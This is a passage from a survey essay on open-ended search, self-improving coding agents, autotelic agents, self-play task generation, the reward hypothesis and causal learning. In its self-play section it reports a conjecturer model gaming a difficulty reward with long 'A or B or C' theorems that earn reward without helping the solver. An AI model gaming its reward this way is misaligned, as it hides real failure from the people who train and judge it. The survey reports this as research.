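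The two readings are compatible. Chollet was right that a model that answers immediately from what it has learned would do badly on unfamiliar tasks, and that searching for explicit rules would help. The results count against the stronger view that such search needs a separate kind of system. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and keeps that reasoning in the conversation, so their use of memory comes partly from standard training. Program induction now looks like something a well-trained language model can do if it has somewhere to store its intermediate work.

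It is less clear how intelligent these models are by Chollet's own definition. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it needed very little experience of each game. But intelligence by this definition also depends on what a system knew beforehand. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test based on innate human knowledge shouldn't be used for systems that start with much more, and that nobody should be able to practise for it. Astra had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and a laboratory can create thousands of similar games for training, but outsiders can't tell how much any of this helped.

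*ARC Prize 2025* raised this concern about earlier reasoning models, whose success seemed to depend on whether their training had covered the relevant knowledge. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related tasks. Small models with less prior knowledge come closer to the comparison Chollet wanted, and they do much worse. One that Faisal describes, which has 76 million parameters and started training from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

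If someone wants help with an unfamiliar task, it may not matter whether the helper relies on prior knowledge or learns quickly. The difference matters more in a new field of science, where there is little relevant knowledge to absorb in advance.

Chollet also warned that success on ARC might not carry over to other abilities, just as progress in chess had not fulfilled the hopes that the AI pioneer Allen Newell expressed in 1973. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. According to Faisal, the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

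## The case for open-ended search without a fixed objective

Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a definite way to win. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who developed their ideas through work on evolutionary algorithms at the University of Central Florida, think that a definite goal becomes a poorer guide as it gets more ambitious. The steps that lead to a major discovery often don't resemble it, so a search that rewards resemblance to the goal discards them.

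In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call an objective deceptive when pursuing it directly can prevent a search from reaching it. They give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that holds a finger at each end and tightens when the fingers are pulled apart. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which looks like a step backwards if progress is measured by the distance between them. Designers can sometimes get round this by rewarding each intermediate step in turn, but for an unsolved problem nobody knows what those steps are.

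### Novelty search

Their alternative, novelty search, rewards a candidate for doing something new, whether or not it brings the goal closer. In their main experiment, each candidate is a small neural network that steers a simulated robot through a maze. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It runs each robot for a fixed time and describes its behaviour in a few numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot stops.
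2. It compares that behaviour $x$ with those of the other current robots and an archive of earlier ones. The novelty of $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

3. It adds the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. It picks the most novel robots as parents and makes altered copies of their networks.

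Suppose earlier robots stopped at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and that $k$ is 2. The maze experiment uses squared distances, so a robot that stops at (2, 2) has a novelty of 1, while one that reaches (6, 5) has a novelty of 33 and is much more likely to become a parent. The program uses the goal only to end the search once a robot reaches it.

The networks start tiny and gain neurons and connections over time, so simple behaviours tend to appear first. Once robots have crashed into all the nearby walls, a later robot has to get down a corridor to stop somewhere new.

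Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with rewarding closeness to the goal and with choosing parents at random. The table shows how many runs solved each maze:

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while rewarding closeness to the goal took about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends that stop near the goal, and rewarding closeness worked no better than chance there.

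The researchers designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so it was bound to defeat this objective. Measuring distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line would have pointed the robots the right way, but that requires knowing the route in advance, which nobody does for an unsolved problem. In a second experiment, which had no deliberate traps, two-legged robots evolved for novelty walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots evolved to walk far.

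### Choosing what counts as new

Novelty search still depends on a person to decide what counts as behaviour. Describing a robot by where it stops is very convenient when the task is to reach a place. When Lehman and Stanley instead described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze could look identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

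A search for novelty can also fail if there are too many ways to be new. With two outer walls removed, a robot could score well by wandering into empty space in a slightly different direction from the others, without learning anything about the maze.

Lehman and Stanley reply that a large space of behaviours isn't a problem in itself. They described each robot by 200 points along its path, or 400 numbers instead of two, and novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. Whether easy novelty runs out matters more. Walls and gravity make it run out for robots, but a program that writes text could produce new gibberish for ever.

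One remedy is to require every candidate to meet a minimum standard. Another is to reward both novelty and progress. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, rewarding novelty alone produced solutions fastest, while rewarding both produced more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better than pursuing an objective.

### Picbreeder

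Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. It showed a user 15 images, the user picked one or more as parents, and the site produced 15 variations. Users could also continue from pictures that others had published. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and output its colour or brightness. Users found butterflies, cars and a well-known skull, often through pictures that looked nothing like them. The skull's ancestors include shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

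Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six of these pictures as targets. They ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm, but scored images by their similarity to the target instead of having people choose them. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reproduced it | Connections in the original | Average connections when reproduced |
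|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | 57 | – |

The skull's lineage on Picbreeder involved about 1,100 images, while each failed run tried 4.5 million. The algorithm and the type of network could produce a skull, so the similarity score must have misdirected the search.

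The comparison is less fair than it looks, however, because the figure of 1,100 leaves out all the lineages that led to other pictures. If Picbreeder started again, it would probably never produce the same skull. Woolley and Stanley accept this and say that Picbreeder's real achievement is that it keeps producing interesting pictures of some kind. That is a good reason to use open-ended search for exploration, but someone who needs a treatment for a particular disease can't accept a different discovery, however interesting.

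### The same skull from two different networks

Gradient descent, the method that trains today's large models, can reproduce the target image. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the network that generates the skull into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it to output the right colour for each pixel. The trained network produced a virtually identical skull, but their concern is what happens inside the network.

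Because the input is a position, each neuron's activity across all inputs also forms a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, these pictures are an asymmetrical patchwork until the last layer. Kumar and colleagues found that varying single weights in the Picbreeder network made the skull's mouth open or made it wink, whereas varying weights in the trained network only distorted the picture.

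They call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models, and that these representations harm generalisation, creativity and continual learning.

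The order of learning may explain the difference. Picbreeder's users found a symmetrical shape long before they found a skull, and the images bred from that shape inherited its symmetry. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic for use in calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly.

The evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have learned either one general method or more separate ones. Kumar and colleagues mention that fractured knowledge might become unified through grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data later switches to a general rule. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) discusses that connection.

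The main experiment is also very small, training one network on one picture, with two more pictures in an appendix. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must produce this disorder. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to the same sort of problem, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns.

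Human taste might also partly explain the skull network's orderly structure. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images make the choices. The skull network it produced was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but had no neat controls for features such as the mouth.

Kumar and colleagues expected fractured representations to do the most damage at the frontiers of knowledge, where models have few examples to learn from. Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 counts against the strongest version of this worry, because Claude did highly original mathematics even though its representations may well be fractured.

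### A definition of open-endedness

An endless stream of new things isn't necessarily interesting. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended, for a particular observer, if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the system's $T$-th product after studying the first $t$. The two conditions are:

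- **Novelty:** for every $T>t$ there is a later $T'$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.
- **Learnability:** whenever $t<t'<T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.

Suppose an engineer studies the first ten aircraft from an automatic design system. The engineer's prediction error is 2 for the 12th design and 5 for the 20th, so the later design is more novel. If studying five more designs reduces the error for the 20th to 3, the designs are also learnable. Novelty and learnability both depend on the observer, since a mouse would learn nothing from these designs and an alien expert might find nothing new in them.

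A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer knows the odds for each pixel, they have nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

By this definition, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is open-ended for human players, even though its goal, to win, is fixed. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. Open-endedness therefore doesn't always require giving up an externally set goal. AlphaGo could keep discovering strategies because its opponent, another copy of itself, kept improving, but its discoveries were all about Go.

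Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended for an observer able to model that dataset, because eventually nothing in the dataset will be new to that observer. They acknowledge that retraining on new data, or using the model's context to combine ideas and check them, weakens this argument. The argument applies much better to pretraining alone than to today's agents, which run experiments and respond to the results.

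### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, another researcher in the field and a co-author of the skull paper, wants to automate the invention of AI itself. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would start from something simple and learn as much as possible, including how to learn. It has three pillars:

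1. The algorithm searches for network architectures.
2. It searches for the learning rules those networks use.
3. It creates the environments in which they learn.

Clune argues partly from the history of the field. Programmers first wrote vision systems by hand, then designed visual features and let a learning algorithm combine them, and finally let networks learn everything, which worked best. Clune also argues that the approach has already succeeded once, when Darwinian evolution produced the human mind. But Clune accepts that evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows how much of it an engineer could skip.

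The third pillar was the least developed in 2019. Its best-known example is POET, an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses together with simulated walkers, each with its own course. POET makes small changes to the courses, looks for challenging new ones that separate the better walkers from the worse, and trains the walkers on them. It also occasionally moves walkers between courses.

These transfers let skills learned on one course serve as stepping stones to another. Suppose a walker on flat ground has learned to shuffle along on its knees, and more practice only makes it shuffle faster. A walker on a course with tree stumps has to learn to stand. If it is then moved to the flat course, it may soon outrun the shuffler. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET's walkers learned to handle courses that direct training on those courses could not solve. However, POET can vary the terrain only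 in ways its designers allowed, and it runs out of challenges once the walkers can cope with every such terrain.

Clune thought it more likely than not that AI-generating algorithms would reach general AI before the manual approach, though he was highly uncertain. So far, transformers designed by people and trained on human writing have got much further than anything that started from scratch. Recent open-ended systems therefore tend to build on these models. OMNI, for example, uses a language model to judge which new tasks people would find interesting.

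### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing and keeps an archive of past versions, much as novelty search does.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

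An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. In simplified form, its weight is

$$\frac{\text{score}}{1+\text{number of children}}$$

An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.30, so the system is three times as likely to pick it. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.

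After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by today's standards, but comparisons between versions of the system are still informative. Progress was slower in a version that always built on the latest agent, and in another where the original agent made all the changes. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

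Even so, this only partly departs from fixed objectives. The benchmark score influences which agents have descendants, and people chose the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rules for selecting parents and left the underlying language model unchanged. They suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, so that improvement no longer depends on a single objective.

Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by all its descendants, so an agent that scores poorly can still count as valuable if its descendants do well. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience with each other. Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). However, people still decide what counts as an improvement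 by choosing the tests. Likewise, people write the function that scores each program in FunSearch, a DeepMind system that evolves programs and has found new results in pure mathematics.

### New concepts and how to judge them

Cao and Yang explain in *Beyond Fixed Representations* (July 2026) why this dependence is hard to remove. They identify two gaps between current AI and open-ended intelligence. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts, such as entropy or negative numbers, instead of recombining existing ones. The verifier gap is the difficulty of telling whether a new concept is worth keeping.

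They propose two conditions for a useful new concept $\pi$. First, it should shorten the solutions to a family of tasks $F$ by more than it costs to define:

$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f\in F} L'(f) \;<\; \sum_{f\in F} L(f)$$

Here $L(\pi)$ is the length of the concept's definition, and $L(f)$ and $L'(f)$ are the lengths of the shortest solutions to task $f$ that the system can find within its search budget, without and with the concept. A concept that takes 20 bits to define and saves 3 bits per task is worth having if it helps with ten tasks, but not if it helps with only five. Second, the concept should let the system solve some tasks it previously couldn't.

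The conditions don't fit together well as written. Cao and Yang give an unsolved task an infinite length, so if the second condition holds, the right-hand side of the first is infinite. Any concept that makes the whole family solvable then meets the first condition, however much it adds to the left-hand side. Applying the first condition only to tasks that were already solvable would fix this.

Programs can already invent concepts in narrow settings. DreamCoder solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of code into named functions, and uses them in later tasks. Cao and Yang object that people supply its tasks and scoring. GPT-6 Astra's notation for ARC-AGI-3 games is a newer, small-scale example, and there too the game determined whether the notation was useful.

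The verifier gap is the harder problem. Sometimes the test is clear but slow, as when a drug needs years of trials. Other times, the tasks that would show a concept's value don't exist yet, because people need the concept to think of them. Cao and Yang suggest that groups of exploring agents should preserve apparently useless ideas until a use appears. Storing ideas in an archive takes few resources, but a system with a limited budget still has to decide which ones to develop.

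Picbreeder's users made that decision by taste, and a language model can now imitate human taste well enough to guide a search. But it may favour ideas that resemble those people already like. Many European mathematicians resisted negative numbers for centuries, and a model trained on their writings might have rejected negative numbers too.

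## The case for agents that set their own goals

Novelty search ignores the final goal while it searches, but a person still decides what counts as new. Some researchers want the agent to decide what to attempt. Their case mixes three claims that need different arguments. The first is practical: agents learn more when they invent goals to practise. The second is that reward is a poor account of what a goal is. The third and most radical is that only a living thing, or at least a system that maintains itself, can have goals of its own. Nearly all the experiments concern the first claim, which someone could accept while rejecting the other two.

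### Practising self-chosen goals

Children spend much of their time on problems that nobody set them, such as balancing one block on another. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses the word autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals in this way. It defines a goal as a compact representation, such as the coordinates where a block should end up, together with a function that measures whether the agent has succeeded.

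The agent chooses its actions with a goal-conditioned policy, a network that takes in both the current situation and the goal. One network can therefore learn to push a block to any point on a table. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent observes its situation and picks a goal.
2. It acts on the policy's output and stores what happens.
3. It scores the attempt with the goal's own success function, so it needs no reward from outside.
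4. It improves the policy by reinforcement learning. More advanced agents also improve how they represent, judge and pick goals.

Agents can also learn from failed attempts. If a robot tries to push a block to the edge of the table and the block stops in the middle, the robot can relabel the attempt as a successful push to the middle.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent that is free to choose could waste its time on goals it has already mastered or can never reach. A common remedy is to practise the goals on which its success rate is changing. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, describe an agent that regularly tests itself on each kind of goal. Its learning progress $LP_i$ on goal $i$ is its success rate in the latest batch of tests minus its rate in the batch before. With $N$ kinds of goal, it practises goal $i$ with probability

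$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of choices that it makes at random. Take a robot arm with three goals and $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| Goal | Earlier success | Latest success | Progress | Chance of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a chosen point | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 6.7% |
| Push a block that is out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 6.7% |
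| Stack two blocks | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 86.7% |

The robot mostly practises stacking. The formula uses the absolute value of progress, so the robot also returns to skills it is losing. If stacking then rises to 60% while touching falls to 85%, each has a 46.7% chance of being chosen.

CURIOUS controlled a simulated arm that could move two cubes. It learned to reach, then push a cube, then place one in the air, and finally stack them. In one test, the researchers shifted the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while an otherwise identical agent that picked kinds of goal at random took 78,000. Its advantage over the random agent also grew as the researchers added impossible goals.

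But estimates of progress can be noisy. If an agent's true success rate is stuck at 50%, two batches of ten tests will typically differ by about 20 points by chance, which looks just like the progress on stacking. Larger batches reduce the noise but take time away from practice.

Testing every goal becomes impractical when there are thousands. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model 25,000 goals in a text-based world where it could pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. 80% of the goals were impossible, and only about 25 involved raising a carnivore. MAGELLAN trains a copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the wording of a goal, so practising one goal also updates its estimates for similar goals. It measures progress by comparing its current prediction with an older one.

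After 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 per goal, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to succeed at least 90% of the time in every category of achievable goal. Picking goals uniformly did not reach that level, and neither did tracking each goal separately. A version whose designers had sorted the goals into groups in advance, with all the impossible ones together, learned faster than MAGELLAN. Choosing goals by learning progress clearly helps when many are impossible, and good expert guidance can help more.

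### Language models that propose their own tasks

A language model can write a new task instead of choosing one from a list. In *Absolute Zero*, the same model proposes programming tasks and solves them, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Some tasks ask for a program's output, some for an input that would produce a given output, and some for a program that fits several examples. If the model solves a task in a share $s$ of its attempts, it earns this reward for having proposed it:

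$$r = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\end{cases}$$

A task that it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best rival of the same size, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6%. But another rival, trained on 484,000 selected problems, scored 45.8% on mathematics alone, compared with 39.1% for the model given this training.

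The reward measures difficulty rather than learning progress. A task that the model solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75 whether the model is about to master it or will never get better at it. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) reward progress directly in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. A teacher model proposes problems, a student model trains on them, and the teacher's reward is the student's improvement on problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts. This takes a lot of compute, because each reward requires a training run.

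*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the progress instead. It calculates the direction in which training on a proposed task would move the model's parameters, and the direction that would most improve the model on 32 reference problems in mathematics. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. The experiment also included a version that rewarded the model only for solving tasks, and not for proposing good ones:

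| Method | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Reward for solving only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Added reward for difficulty, as in *Absolute Zero* | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Added reward for estimated progress | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came without any reward for proposing. The difficulty reward added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics. The reward for estimated progress did better on both, but its mathematics result varied by almost three points between runs, so part of the mathematics gain may be luck.

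A worse problem appears in longer training, when the model that invents the tasks can earn reward without helping the solver improve. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave one model, the solver, 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean and had a second model, the conjecturer, invent practice theorems. When they rewarded the conjecturer only for difficulty and didn't show it the target theorems, it produced many hard theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they showed it the targets but kept the same reward, more than 80% of its theorems eventually took the form "A or B or C", and their conclusions grew to almost ten times the usual length. These theorems were hard enough to earn reward but taught the solver little. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that models that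 write questions in ordinary language also stagnate early, at about the time the solver stops improving.

To fix this, Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a third copy of the model that scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. With the guide, the system solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone never solved. The 7-billion-parameter solver also outperformed a 671-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each theorem. That comparison favours the smaller model, which trained on the same theorems and generated 6.3 million attempts, while the larger one made about 13,000. Freezing the conjecturer worked less well, because the solver soon mastered everything the conjecturer could propose.

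These methods depend on a program that can check answers. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extends them to open-ended questions. One model writes tasks based on documents, another answers them, and a frozen copy of the original model writes a marking scheme for each task and grades the answers. Scores rose by up to 10.4 points, and the method matched or beat training on about 9,000 prompts selected by people. Self-grading is riskier than checking answers with a program, though. Agent0, described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), treats the majority vote among the model's own answers as correct, so training will reinforce any mistake the model makes most of the time.

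### Whose goals these are

In every one of these systems, people made some of the choices:

| System | What the system chooses | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| CURIOUS | Which kind of goal to practise | The kinds of goal and the tests for success |
| MAGELLAN | Which of 25,000 goals to practise | The goals and the tests for success |
| Absolute Zero | The programs and inputs in each task | The three forms of task, the difficulty reward and the checker |
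| CompassPlay, in coding | The programs and inputs in each task | The forms of task, the checker and the 32 problems that define progress |
| Self-play with a guide | The practice theorems | The target theorems and the guide's standards |
| SCOPE | The questions and marking schemes | The documents and the training rewards |

Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long test run and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found. The researchers therefore supplied the system's standard for a good theorem, even though the system invented the theorems itself.

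Whether an agent counts as autotelic also depends on where someone draws its boundary. In their survey, Colas and colleagues discuss Agent57, a game-playing program that picks a new balance between game score and curiosity before each game. Its developers treated this as a training technique, but Colas and colleagues point out that if the part that picks the balance belongs to the agent, then Agent57 chooses its own goals. By that reasoning, a thermostat that picks its target temperature at random also chooses its own goals.

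A stricter test is whether the agent can revise the standard it uses to pick and judge goals. None of the systems in the table can. CURIOUS can practise stacking less often, but it can't replace learning progress as its basis for choosing goals. This doesn't weaken the practical claim, since a student can benefit from choosing exercises for an exam somebody else wrote. But the experiments are evidence only that agents can benefit from choosing their own practice within an externally set goal, much as Sutton's OaK creates subproblems to help it earn its main reward.

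### When a reward can express a goal

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. Unlike "reward is enough", which is a claim about how intelligence arises, the hypothesis is about what goals are.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when it is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the agent's latest experience can express those preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

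- **Completeness:** for any two options, the goal ranks one higher or ranks them equal.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
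- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same event in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the event.

The value $u$ of an event $t$ followed by a history $h$ is then

$$u(t \text{ then } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(t)$ is the factor from the last condition.

Ordinary goals can break these conditions. A diner who wants variety prefers meat after a day of fish, and fish after a day of meat. This violates temporal indifference, because the earlier meal reverses the preference instead of just scaling it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that rewards of this simple kind cannot express some tasks. Including yesterday's meal in the agent's observation easily fixes the diner's case, because the reward can then depend on both meals.

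Limits on averages cause more trouble. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while averaging no more than one complaint a day. It prefers plan A, with 10 deliveries and one complaint a day, to plan B, with 12 deliveries and two complaints, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, the firm must use a cautious plan with 6 deliveries and no complaints. Combined with A, this averages 8 deliveries and half a complaint. Combined with B, it averages 9 deliveries and one complaint, which is within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. This reversal violates independence, and remembering more of the past doesn't help.

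Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, build on this result. The dogmas are a focus on environments at the expense of agents, the view of learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution, and the reward hypothesis. They want the field to abandon the first two but only to be more careful about the third, and they admit that a hypothesis meant to organise research is hardly a dogma.

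Their main worry about reward is that it assumes completeness. A single number always ranks two options or makes them exactly equal, but some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure. Lacking a common measure is different from being equal. If someone ranked a walk on the beach and a good breakfast exactly equal, a slightly better breakfast would settle the choice. Often it doesn't, which suggests that the person has no exact ranking of the two.

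The criticism shows that a reward cannot express every goal, but it is only a limited objection to the standard method. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. A verifier that grades finished work provides a reward of this kind. A system trained on such rewards can also follow an instruction to keep complaints below one a day, even if no reward captures everything the firm prefers.

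The theorem also doesn't support self-chosen goals over imposed ones, because it applies in the same way whether the preferences belong to the agent or to its designer. Either could choose a goal that meets all five conditions or one that doesn't.

### Living things and their goals

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2022 that no algorithm can have the kind of agency that general intelligence requires. A bacterium takes in sugar to rebuild the membrane and enzymes that let it take in sugar. If it fails, it dies, so sugar is good for the bacterium itself. Losing a game does nothing to a chess program and is bad only by the standard its programmers chose. Roli and Kauffman had already described a huge gap between the evolution of life and artificial systems in *Emergence of Organisms* (2020).

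The 2022 argument also concerns what an agent can notice. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what someone is trying to do. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman think organisms keep finding such opportunities, while an algorithm stays within the possibilities its programmers defined. Jaeger and other colleagues develop the point in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. Before an organism can apply any rule, it has to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem by working out what is relevant. They argue that every organism, even a bacterium, can do this, and that algorithms can't fully capture the process.

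Functionalists reply that something is a goal because of the part it plays in a system's behaviour, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a machine has a goal if it represents a future state, works towards it, detects failure and changes its plans. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* objects to the stronger view that mind and life are the same thing, because that view makes artificial minds impossible by definition. The paper points to a more neutral idea of an agent, which leaves open whether robots could acquire agency without a biological foundation.

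The argument about screwdrivers is weaker than the one about survival. Even if nobody can list every use in advance, a program may still come up with new ones, just as a short program can print numbers forever without storing a list. GPT-6 Astra had to work out what mattered in unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, including what counted as winning, and it nearly always succeeded. Those games are far simpler than a bacterium's surroundings, but working them out is a small example of turning an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem. The claim that agency isn't computational also conflicts with Deutsch's argument that a computer can in principle emulate any physical process, including a living cell.

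Self-maintenance may not require chemistry either. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* describes a search in a simulated world for patterns that form by themselves, move, and hold together when disturbed. Simple local rules govern everything in that world, so any such pattern is produced by an algorithm. A defender of the biological view can answer that these patterns don't have to find energy or rebuild their parts, and that a simulated metabolism would not be a real one.

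Organisms didn't choose their most basic goals. Evolution gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar, much as programmers gave CURIOUS its preference for learning progress. If sugar can still be the bacterium's own goal, then an outside origin doesn't by itself prevent a machine's goals from being its own. The remaining difference is that the bacterium dies if it fails to feed itself. A robot that had to find its own power and replace its own worn parts would likewise stop working if it failed, and researchers could test whether this risk matters for intelligence by comparing that robot with an identical one whose owner powered and repaired it.

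## Can a system learn cause and effect by prediction alone?

The disagreement over whether a system can learn cause and effect by prediction alone mixes three questions: whether observations are enough to identify causes, whether text about other people's experiments supplies the missing information, and whether a system learns causes directly by acting. A system can learn by reducing its prediction error whether it observes, reads or acts, so the disagreement is largely about what data it gets.

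### What observation can settle

Thomas's two-variable example showed that several mechanisms can produce identical observations but respond differently to interventions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that even complete knowledge of the observations is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

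With further assumptions, a system can learn cause and effect from observed data. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from a sequence of tokens if the tokens are ordered in time and satisfy standard causal assumptions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* has a similar result for networks that forecast several quantities over time. But the assumptions are often doubtful. A common one is that no hidden factor affects two of the variables. A barometer falls before a storm, so a learner with no data on air pressure, which affects both, might conclude that falling barometers cause storms.

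Even when one simple law produces all the data, an accurate predictor may not learn that law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on each planet. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on which part of the data they used.

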